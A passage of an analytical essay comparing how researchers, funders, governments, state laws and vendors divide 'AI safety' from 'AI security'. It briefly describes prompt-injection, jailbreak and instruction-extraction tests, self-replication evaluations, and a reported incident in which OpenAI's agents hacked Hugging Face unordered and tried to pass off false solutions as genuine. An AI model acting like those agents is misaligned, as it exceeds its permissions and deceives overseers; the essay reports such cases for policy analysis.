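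Thacker (2023), in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, reversed the order and made AI security the "overarching term". Under it he put alignment, which he defined as "Prevent AI from killing us", and AI safety, by which he meant stopping a model from saying harmful things. His use of "AI safety" therefore covers only content safety, one of the term's meanings. He also proposed categories for the security of applications, models and software projects.

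The subject of the 2016 paper had to be manageable, the 2021 paper listed problems for researchers to work on, and Thacker wanted to help job applicants and learners find what they were looking for. None of the three sources was meant to measure how researchers divide themselves up.

The meaning of "AI security" was not fully settled either. Thacker used it as an umbrella term, and the British government used it for protecting the public. Both uses contradict the report in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) that experts universally agree the term means protecting models from external threats and disagree only about "safety."

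### Funding programmes and a word count

Funders have sometimes explicitly separated safety from security. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, issued a call for proposals titled *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. NSF later announced awards of $10.9 million. According to Federal News Network, the programme aimed to apply the safety principles behind bridges and aeroplanes to software that keeps adapting after its release.

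The NSF call excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", as Qi and colleagues quote it, but included resilience to "tail-risks", meaning rare, extreme events. An engineer could therefore apply for money to study the one question in a million that makes a hospital's assistant give a fatal dose, but not to defend the assistant against someone trying to find that question. NSF was using something close to the intent test. Under the method test, some of the worst-case work it was willing to fund would have counted as security.

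The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception on the excluded subject. Qi and colleagues treat the two programmes as evidence that funders separate the two goals. That seems right, but the agencies' missions may explain the separation as well as any view about the two fields does, since a military agency has obvious reasons to worry about opponents.

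By contrast, Germany's agency for innovation in cybersecurity has one five-year programme that aims at both reliability and security against manipulation. Cyberagentur (2023) published the call, "Robust and Secure Machine Learning", a week after NSF's. All these programmes began in 2023 or earlier, and NSF has archived its call, whose last deadline was in January 2024, so they are weak evidence of how funders divide the work now.

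Qi and colleagues also counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in Meta's 2023 paper on its language model Llama 2. None of the five concerned the security of AI.

The count is good evidence of the vocabulary in one paper but much weaker evidence of what Meta's researchers did. Jailbreak tests reported under "safety" add to the larger number, as does each mention of a component with "safety" in its name. Searching for "attack", "adversarial" and "jailbreak" too, and repeating the count for other developers' papers, would give a fairer picture.

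Qi and colleagues claim more broadly that such reports seldom discuss a model's weaknesses against attackers systematically. The count only illustrates that claim, and supporting it requires reading the reports. The count still matters to buyers, because anyone who searched the Llama 2 paper for "security" would have learned almost nothing about how well the model resists attack, whatever tests Meta had run.

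### Whether the fields have moved together

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* uses co-authorship to examine how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. It covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It sorts authors into safety and ethics groups by the keywords in their papers and reports that 83.1% of links between co-authors connect people in the same group. The figure doesn't show whether there is a gap between safety and security.

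The study's list of safety keywords includes jailbreaking, prompt injection and adversarial testing, which many security researchers would consider part of their field. A language model then checked each paper, with instructions not to count protection against traditional cybersecurity threats as AI safety. The study also drew on the Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning conference, where 112 of 130 papers (86%) passed both filters as work on safety or ethics. Some of them may have passed because data privacy is on the list of ethics keywords.

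The same method could measure the gap between safety and security. Researchers would label each author, find the share of co-author links within each group, and compare it with the share after randomly shuffling the labels. Labeling would be the hard part because they would have to decide whether jailbreak papers belong to safety or to security, and there are so many of these papers that the decision could largely determine the result.

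*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps which terms appear together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety research. The review interprets one cluster as showing a growing recognition of cybersecurity as part of technological safety. Terms can appear together even when the researchers who specialise in them have no contact, so this too is better evidence of a shared subject than of a shared research community.

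The clearest recent sign of convergence from the security side is *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. The participants ranked possible projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. They placed the study of "self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that runs it, fifth for cost-effectiveness. They placed formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a stated property) to prevent "dangerous or unaligned AI actions" ninth for importance. Both problems had long concerned people who worry about loss of control.

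The paper's authors also come from both fields, including people at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, and Redwood Research, the safety group that took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Some have a commercial interest in the results. Irregular, which employs three of them, sells security assessments, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a company that makes oversight tools for AI agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations on agents could expand that market. RAND, a research organisation that employs several authors, had independent reviewers look for bias. Because of these interests, the rankings are better evidence that security specialists now work on misbehaving agents than of exactly where agents should rank.

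These works suggest that each field has expanded into topics the other studies. A study of safety research classifies prompt injection as a safety topic, and an agenda for security research includes disobedient agents as a security topic. This overlap can develop without the two groups reading each other's papers, and it makes duplicated work more likely.

### Technical conflicts and shared methods

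Some measures that help a model withstand attacks also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. One is adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that make it fail. Qi and colleagues report the same drawback for randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. The noise masks an attacker's small changes, but it can also mask details the model needs.

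Adversarial training may teach the model to ignore clues that are usually reliable but easy to fake. Suppose the hospital's assistant treats "my doctor has already agreed" as a sign that a request is legitimate. After training against liars, it ignores the phrase and refuses some honest patients as well.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how many honest users and attackers the system has. For example, the assistant might receive 1,000 honest questions and 20 attempted attacks a day. If the training raises its error rate on honest questions from 1% to 2% and cuts the attackers' success rate from 40% to 10%, the hospital gets ten more wrong answers a day (1,000 × 0.01) and six fewer successful attacks (20 × 0.3). The training then reduces total harm only if a successful attack does, on average, more than about 1.7 times (10/6) as much harm as a wrong answer. The drop in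 successful attacks is also less certain than the rise in wrong answers, since attackers may find a way to restore their 40% success rate while honest patients keep getting the extra wrong answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that the two goals would often coincide. They suggested that a system built to withstand worst-case attacks might also cope better with rare accidents, and that researchers might be able to unify the two subjects. The results that Qi and colleagues cite are mixed. Moayeri and others found in 2022 that resistance to attack can come at the expense of robustness to natural changes in the data, one of the five problems on the 2016 safety agenda. But Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich found in 2019 that a defence attackers had learned to bypass could still give substantial protection against common image corruptions.

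Openness can also help safety while hurting security. Lin and colleagues note that transparency makes a system easier to debug and trust, but may show an attacker where it is weak. If the hospital published its assistant's full instructions, a doctor might notice that they don't mention kidney disease, but a fraudster would learn which requests trigger an identity check. Releasing a whole model can weaken security further. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to defend an unreleased model against attackers who can send it only a limited number of queries. After a release, attackers can run their own copy and query it without that limit.

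Other methods serve both purposes. A detector for unusual inputs can warn staff that a question is unlike any the model has processed, and can also flag a new kind of misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues want such detectors for both reasons, but warn that operators will stop paying attention if there are too many false alarms. They also propose that a self-driving car compare the images from its several cameras to detect a doctored one, and the same comparison should also detect a dirty lens.

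Formal verification also has a history in safety. Amodei and colleagues describe its use on an aircraft collision-avoidance system but add that it is often not feasible for modern machine learning. For the security agenda, it is therefore more a research goal than a method ready for use.

### Whether the fields should merge

The best reason to keep the fields separate is that they require different skills and evidence. Qi and colleagues write that safety work often needs an understanding of how a system affects society, whereas security work needs people who can think like an attacker and build defences against opponents who adapt. Reviewers in a merged field would have to decide whether to judge each paper by security's worst-case standard or safety's average-case one. Cheap measures that reduce accidents might never get funded if everyone applied the security standard, while under the safety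 standard a defence could pass because it performs well on average and then fail against the first capable attacker.

Lin and colleagues also want funders to know which kind of work they are paying for. That is a reason to label projects clearly, which a funder can do within a single programme.

Separation also has drawbacks, because a field that works alone can become absorbed in its own research problems. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that research on adversarial inputs has concentrated on changes too small for a person to notice, although someone writing malware doesn't care how different it looks as long as it gets past the detector. Closer contact with people who study actual harm might have corrected this sooner.

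The more serious drawback is that neither field addresses some problems. Qi and colleagues give an example from medicine. Makers of medical devices in the United States already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance to make sure that they considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. The remedy was to add an explicit duty about security, which supports naming both subjects at least as well as it supports merging them. In the nuclear industry, where safety and security have been separate for much longer, the International Atomic Energy Agency has suggested that the two communities share more knowledge, which they can do without merging.

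Khlaaf proposes combining the methods while keeping the professions separate. A threat can count as one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can often include the security team's analysis of who might attack and how. At the hospital, the assessment would start with a harm, such as a patient taking a fatal dose, and list its possible causes. Pharmacists would examine a missing fact about kidney disease, security specialists would examine a planted web page, and both groups would contribute their findings to the same assessment. She recommends this where harm is the main concern. It would be less suitable for a company that mainly fears the theft of its model, because a theft may hurt nobody outside the company and might never appear on a list of harms.

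Similar proposals address the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) distinguishes four ways two such fields can relate: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging", in which they work together on shared problems. It recommends critical bridging. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* suggests shared benchmarks and review panels with members from both fields. The NSF and DARPA programmes are a fairly good example of coexistence in separate compartments.

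The argument about skills and evidence justifies separate training and standards of review for safety and security, but not a rule that forbids applicants from considering attackers. A funder could ask applicants whether their project assumes an adversary, then send each proposal to reviewers who can judge the relevant evidence. An exclusion like NSF's probably did little damage when accidents and attacks mostly had different causes. It would be harder to defend for research on AI agents, because a proposal to stop an agent from breaking out of its test environment could count as accident prevention or as defence against an adversary, depending on whether the reviewer thinks an agent can be one.

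## How governments, standards and laws use the terms

Governments have to choose between "safety" and "security" when they name an institution or draft a law. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, fifteen months after founding it. The institute tests advanced AI models.

### The British institute

Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the interior ministry. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle also justified the change by saying that it matched what the public expected of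 such a body and that the AI capabilities that matter most to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months.

The press release excluded bias and freedom of speech. In his letter, Kyle assigned them to other programmes in his department, including a competition for projects that reduce discrimination by AI systems.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, likewise said the institute had focused on security from the start.

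"Always" is wrong as a description of the institute's official purpose. The government's stated aim in November 2023, quoted by eWeek, was to explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. Kyle and Hogarth may still be right about how the scientists spent their time, since a team with a broad mandate may work on only part of it.

The institute's later work supports what Kyle said about loss of control. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests that measure whether an AI agent could copy itself to other computers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covered chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, but also how many people in Britain turn to chatbots for emotional support, a subject that is hard to describe as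 national security or crime.

The UK's AI Safety Institute kept working on much of what researchers call AI safety after it was renamed, although its official remit no longer included bias and it gained a team working on crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* therefore overstated the change in saying that the institute would now be dedicated to countering cyber threats.

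### The American institute

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name without replacing it with "security". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security.

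The same statement uses "security" in at least two senses. CAISI is to help write guidelines for the security of AI systems, which means protecting them. It is also to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in the AI systems of adversary countries. The statement does not mention loss of control, though CAISI may still work on the subject. Kyle, in his statement, did warn of risks "from the models themselves".

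Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift in priorities from reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for the technology policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

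The official statement gives some support to both Carvao and MacKenzie. CAISI stays inside NIST and will keep testing models by agreement with companies, and MacKenzie's reading fits that testing. Carvao's reading fits the priorities better, because CAISI's tasks also include assessing international competition in AI and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Neither task involves measuring whether a system might hurt anybody.

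The two renamings had a common political background. Days before the British announcement, American vice-president JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios reported the British plan alongside that speech. The British documents don't give American pressure as a reason, and the timing alone doesn't show that it was one.

### The argument over a national-security remit

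The British documents support a reasonable case for a narrower institute. The worst risks include chemical and biological weapons, and the people who understand those best often work for the state. The institute's partners include the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and few universities or companies could draw on them as much. If other officials can deal with bias, the institute should spend its limited staff time where it has this advantage. Kyle adds the economic argument that the country can't benefit fully from AI unless somebody reduces its dangers.

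This case depends on the other officials doing their part. It also assumes that security work can proceed without the work left outside it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, disputed that assumption, saying "We can't be secure when AI is unsafe" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*).

Heidy Khlaaf's objection is about methods. By 2025 she was chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (Khlaaf, 2025), she welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the dangers of military AI. But she warned against "superficial scrutiny" that would clear such systems for use before they were ready, and wanted evaluations kept separate from industry partnerships. The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced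 a government partnership with Anthropic, a developer whose models the institute tests.

Khlaaf and West (2025) develop this warning into a full argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, starting with the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that the risk from a nuclear plant should never exceed about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the level people accept in everyday life. Engineers could calculate whether a plant met such a limit, but Starr thought a democratic society had to choose the limit. Khlaaf and West say that nobody has made a comparable choice for AI, and that developers and AI safety organisations have set their own standards instead, which they justify by citing an arms race with China.

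Khlaaf and West use the term "safety revisionism" for keeping familiar engineering terms while dropping the methods behind them. One example is the safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework treats a safety case as a way to set targets and reduce risk, when its purpose is to establish whether a system meets an existing target.

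Engineers express some of these targets as safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective function may fail when needed. Suppose a hospital's assistant would, if nobody checked its answers, recommend a fatal dose five times a year, and the hospital may tolerate one such recommendation in 1,000 years. An automatic dose check then has to reduce the risk by a factor of 5 × 1,000 = 5,000:

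largest permitted probability of failure = 1 / 5,000 = 0.02%

That puts the check at level 3 of 4, which covers failure probabilities from 0.01% to 0.1%. Someone had to specify the danger, the setting and the tolerable rate to reach that figure. What AI developers call a capability evaluation is a general test of what a model can do, and it starts without any of these being specified. Khlaaf and West compare such tests to certifying a "generic" vehicle, whereas aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

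Their main evidence comes from a Pentagon task force that was supposed to work out how to evaluate AI models. It took the capability approach and ended by creating a unit for rapid experiments. They say that Britain's institute has taken a similar approach, but they don't examine any of its evaluations, so their case against the institute is weaker than the one against the Pentagon.

The institute can reasonably reply that a test of general capability is a sensible place to start. It wants to know whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, and that person could use the model anywhere, for a purpose that no description of intended use would cover. Khlaaf and West accept that such evaluations can be useful if they are designed systematically. Their objection is strongest when an official treats a good result as evidence that the model is fit for a specific military or medical job that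 the evaluation did not examine.

### The official texts compared

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance that lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The European Union's AI Act is binding and has been in force since August 2024, though its duties start in stages. Article 15 sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as some medical ones. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, covers the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which includes a "Safety and Security" chapter, helps developers comply with Article 55.

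California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) are three American state laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. The table shows how each law treats theft of a model's weights, misuse by a person, and loss of control.

| Text | Defining words | Weight theft | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
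| NIST framework | Safe: no state in which "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". Secure: "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" | Yes, under "secure" | Yes, under "resilient" | Not by name, but "safe" includes being able to shut a system down |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Only through attacks on confidentiality, under "cybersecurity" | Only if an outsider exploits a weakness, under "cybersecurity" | Not by name |
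| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Yes, under "cybersecurity" | Yes, as a "systemic risk" | Yes, as a "systemic risk" |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Loss of control: people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Yes, under "security mitigations" | Yes, as a "systemic risk" | Yes, as a "systemic risk" |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk includes "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Yes, as a "critical safety incident" if it kills or injures someone | Yes, as a "catastrophic risk" if the harm is large enough | Yes, under both terms |
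| New York RAISE Act | The same definition of "catastrophic risk" as California's | Yes, under "cybersecurity practices" | As in California | Yes, as a "catastrophic risk" |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident includes "exfiltration of, the model weights" | As in California, and under "cybersecurity practices" | As in California | Yes, under both terms |

NIST's definition of "safe" is nearly the same as the one in ISO 25010, so it also covers dangers that attackers cause. A buyer who asks for a system "safe in NIST's sense" is therefore asking for protection against such attacks, perhaps without meaning to.

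Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies something close to the intent test, without using the word "safety" for either category. It puts errors and faults under "robustness" and attacks by unauthorised outsiders under "cybersecurity". The Act's preamble draws this line less clearly for general-purpose models. It includes accidental leaks of a model under cybersecurity, along with theft and attempts to get round the model's safety measures, such as jailbreaks. An engineer who posted the weights online by mistake would therefore have caused a cybersecurity failure, even though he attacked nothing.

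The EU code comes closest to giving each term a separate meaning. Its safety measures cover what a model does and what users can do with it, and its security measures cover who can obtain the model. This resembles the direction test, except that the security measures are also meant to protect the public, in this case from someone who steals the weights. A developer could adopt the same security measures only to protect its trade secrets, which is not the code's purpose.

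### What the American states count as a safety incident

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in early October 2026. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The state amended the act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but several of its main duties start a year later.

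All three laws place their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. A hospital that buys an AI assistant has no duties under these laws, but the company that made the underlying model may.

"Catastrophic risk" also has a high threshold. In the Illinois text, the model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Using a model to write fraudulent letters to bank customers is misuse, but none of these laws would treat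 it as a catastrophic risk.

The definition also excludes information from a model that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion is relevant to the dispute about jailbreaks. If a user gets past a chatbot's guardrails and receives bomb-making instructions copied from a library book, security researchers would record a broken guardrail, but the information would not count as a catastrophic risk under the definition.

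Weight theft is a security matter under the intent, direction, method and design tests, but California and Illinois call it a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copies a model's weights in March and somebody first uses them to injure a person in September, the theft doesn't meet the injury requirement until September. The developer's protection was already poor in March, so an auditor who counted only critical safety incidents would learn about the weakness six months late.

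The laws also address weak protection directly by requiring each large developer to publish a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework". In New York and Illinois, the plan must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". Internal parties include dishonest employees, but the wording doesn't settle whether a model that copied its own weights to another computer would count as an internal party. The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident avoids this problem because it covers the unauthorised removal of weights by anyone or anything.

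The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of these definitions, although the Illinois law wasn't yet in force. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack that no person had ordered, which is one of the three routes to catastrophe, but no published account describes damage near $1 billion. OpenAI also clearly lost control of the agents for a time, but loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

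The remaining, fourth kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer could cite METR's finding that the agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, but the state could answer that the agents aimed to pass off false solutions as genuine and that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Both positions seem arguable, so one of the best-known failures of control so far might not have counted as a "critical safety incident" in Illinois.

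Reporting deadlines also vary. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer with customers in all three states will need to decide quickly whether it must report an event, perhaps before it knows whether a person or a model was responsible.

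### What an auditor has to examine

Illinois requires an independent audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of California's SB 53 that required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't include that requirement.

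A developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

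The auditor's main task is to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frontier AI frameworks. That section covers both subjects, with one item requiring cybersecurity practices for the weights and another requiring the developer to manage the risk that a model gets around human oversight during internal use. The Act has "safety" in its title but defines neither "safety" nor "security" on its own. Even the Act's supporters use different wording. Illinois State Association of Counties' *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the required document a "safety and security framework", a phrase the Act doesn't use.

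This matters first when the developer chooses an auditor. The Act requires the auditor to have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models". If safety means alignment, a firm of alignment researchers who have never tested a computer network might qualify, and would have to judge how well the developer protects its weights. If safety also covers security, a firm of security specialists might qualify, and would have to judge tests for loss of control. A careful auditor will bring in both kinds of expert, however a court would read the word.

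The missing definitions also make it hard to judge "substantial" compliance. Suppose a developer tests thoroughly for loss of control but lets 200 employees copy its unreleased weights without approval. The Act has no rule for weighing the thorough testing against the poor access control. The auditor must reach an overall view, but he must also describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, so he can report on safety and security separately. A regulator would learn more from that than from a single favourable opinion.

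What an audit covers also depends on the developer's own document, because the Act makes each developer set the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of catastrophe. If one developer's threshold is help that would let a novice make a biological weapon and another's is help that only an expert could use, their auditors will check different things, and both developers may comply. This is close to Khlaaf and West's complaint that the companies decide how much risk is acceptable. A compliance audit doesn't resolve that complaint, because the auditor checks conduct against a limit that the developer chose.

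The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section of the Act, so the required audit doesn't directly cover it. The auditor would examine how the developer's framework deals with identifying and responding to incidents, but need not check whether every report reached the state on time. The Act also describes federal audits that could replace the Illinois one, and those must cover incident reporting. A developer that wants its auditor to check the reports under Illinois law should ask for that in the contract.

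The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but readers outside the company will see only a redacted copy. The developer may redact material for reasons that include trade secrets, public safety and its own cybersecurity. Findings about weak protection of the model's weights are an obvious candidate for removal, since they could help a thief. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redactions are meant to protect. A hospital that reads the published copy before choosing a supplier may therefore learn a good deal about tests for loss of control and almost nothing about how well the weights are protected, even if the auditor spent equal time on each.

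## What vendors sell under the two names

The audit that Illinois requires is one of many services that vendors sell as "AI safety", "AI security" or both. Two vendors may use the same name for different work, or different names for the same work, so the table sorts the services by what the vendor does. The last column gives the names vendors tend to use.

| Service | What the customer provides | What the customer receives | Usual name |
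|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | A list of systems to attack, and limits on the attack | The weaknesses found, how the testers got in, and advice on repairs | Security |
| AI red teaming | Access to an assistant or agent, and a list of things it must not do | The attacks that worked, often ranked by severity | Either, or both |
| Evaluation of ordinary use | Typical questions, and a standard for judging the answers | An error rate | Safety, quality or "evals" |
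| Runtime filter | Live traffic to and from the model | Software that blocks or reports suspected attacks | Security |
| Content moderation | Text, images or sound, and a list of unwanted kinds of content | A category, a score or a block for each item | Safety |
| Model scanning | Model files and the software they depend on | A list of suspicious files and components | Security |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | A model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off | An estimate of the worst it can do or help people do | Either |
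| Audit or certification | Documents, records and access to staff | An opinion or certificate on whether the organisation meets stated criteria | Either, or "assurance" |

Penetration testing has the most settled name. Red Hat, a software company, lists it under security and notes that servers and other ordinary software often make up most of an AI system. One of its examples is a server that connects a model to an outside tool and is open to the internet without a login. A tester could find that weakness without querying the model.

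Of the names vendors use, "AI red teaming" has the least settled meaning. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, launched its AI red teaming service in November 2024 to assess an organisation's "AI security posture" against threats such as model tampering and data poisoning. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a page of developer documentation, offers companies a managed service for finding "unsafe, insecure, or policy-violating behavior". OWASP, best known for its lists of security weaknesses in software, also covers bias and user trust in the project described in its *Red Teaming & Evaluation*. A hospital that orders "red teaming" might get a search for tampered training data, a week of attempts to provoke its assistant into misbehaving, or a check on whether the assistant treats some patients worse than others.

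Promptfoo publishes a small example of such a test. The tool sends a model three requests. One asks how to make explosives, another asks for a summary of an article with a command planted in it, and the last asks the model to reveal its standing instructions. A second language model compares each answer with written criteria and marks it pass or fail. To pass the article test, the model has to discuss the article and ignore the command. Promptfoo labels the explosives test "safety" and the other two "security", though the tool runs all three in the same way.

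OpenAI separates red teaming from "evals", which measure whether a system behaves as intended. Red Hat lists a similar tool, the evaluation harness, under safety. It measures how likely a model is to produce harmful answers. The hospital could use tests like these to learn how often honest patients get a wrong dose.

Runtime filters and content moderation both check what passes between users and a model, and one product can do both jobs. Cisco puts prompt injection detection and jailbreak prevention under "runtime security", and output filtering under "content safety". A content filter may miss a planted command written in polite language, and it may flag an angry patient's insult that isn't an attack.

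Model scanners examine a model's files rather than its answers. Some model files can run code on the computer that opens them, so a scanner looks for hidden programs and tampered components before anyone loads the model. Cisco counts 22 types of threat in the model supply chain, including fake packages whose names resemble those of real ones. A clean scan is some evidence that a downloaded model won't take over the hospital's server, but it doesn't test whether the model gives correct doses.

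Dangerous-capability evaluations are mostly for developers and governments. One example is ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The British institute has done this kind of work under both of its names.

Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* announced an "assurance" practice that would combine methods from safety and security. The firm says the two terms aren't interchangeable and that each area needs separate assessment, so a customer should expect both safety and security findings from one engagement.

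### Where five vendors put jailbreaks, bias and data leaks

Vendors also publish their own definitions. The shortest comes from ActiveFence, which sells safeguards for generative AI. Its *What is AI Safety and Security?* (2025) defines safety as protecting people from AI and security as protecting AI from people. Red Hat defines security by confidentiality, integrity and availability. It defines safety as keeping a system's behaviour in line with company policies, regulations and ethical standards, and acknowledges that this differs from the traditional use of the word.

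The table compares these two with Cisco, Promptfoo and Knostic.

| Vendor | Jailbreaks | Bias | Data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Security | Safety by its definition, but missing from its list of content categories | Both |
| ActiveFence | Not placed | Safety | Security |
| Promptfoo | Safety in its examples, security under its one-line rule | Safety | Security |
| Red Hat | Security | Safety | Security |
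| Knostic | Not named, but security under its rule | Safety | Security, and also privacy |

All five put bias under safety. Bias is an easy case, because it harms people and usually involves no attacker.

Promptfoo and Red Hat classify jailbreaks differently. Promptfoo treats a jailbreak as one use of prompt injection and sorts attacks by their target, so getting past a model's refusals "breaks safety" and stealing passwords "breaks security". Red Hat lists jailbreaking as a security risk because it bypasses the model's built-in controls, but also says that a harmful output is usually a safety issue. Red Hat's two statements are compatible if the broken guardrail and the harmful answer count as separate failures, as Qi and colleagues propose. If the hospital asked two firms to list its "security" weaknesses, and one followed Promptfoo's examples while the other followed Red Hat's table, only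 the second firm's list would include the patient who talked the assistant into a prescription.

ActiveFence doesn't keep strictly to its own short definition, which puts protecting the public under safety. In its example of a security failure, attackers hijack a model to produce propaganda, so the people who need protection are the public. It also describes the result of weak security as AI "used against users".

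When vendors discuss data leaks, they mostly mean theft, although Red Hat also includes misconfigured systems. Knostic treats privacy as a third subject, concerned with which data an organisation collects, infers and reveals, and points out that nobody can steal data the organisation never collected. Few of the definitions help classify a leak in which an assistant mistakenly shows one patient another's record. Cisco's comes closest, because it lists personal data both as something attackers try to extract and as content a model shouldn't produce.

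In a well-known fraud in January 2024, criminals used AI-generated video to impersonate the chief financial officer of Arup, an engineering firm, on a conference call, and staff in Hong Kong authorised transfers of $25 million. Promptfoo calls this neither a safety nor a security failure of the AI system, because the technology did what it was designed to do. Under Knostic's version of the design test, it would be a safety failure for the same reason. The British government would call it a security issue, since it lists fraud among its reasons for the name "AI Security Institute".

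A vendor's definition doesn't always favour what the vendor sells. Knostic's article ends with an advertisement for a product that protects programmers' tools from attack, but much of the article is about harms that such protection can't prevent. ActiveFence and Red Hat also end by inviting readers to contact them. Red Hat directs readers to its consultants for "AI security and safety discussions". The vendors' definitions are good evidence of what they mean by the words, but not of how well their services work.

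### Cisco's framework in detail

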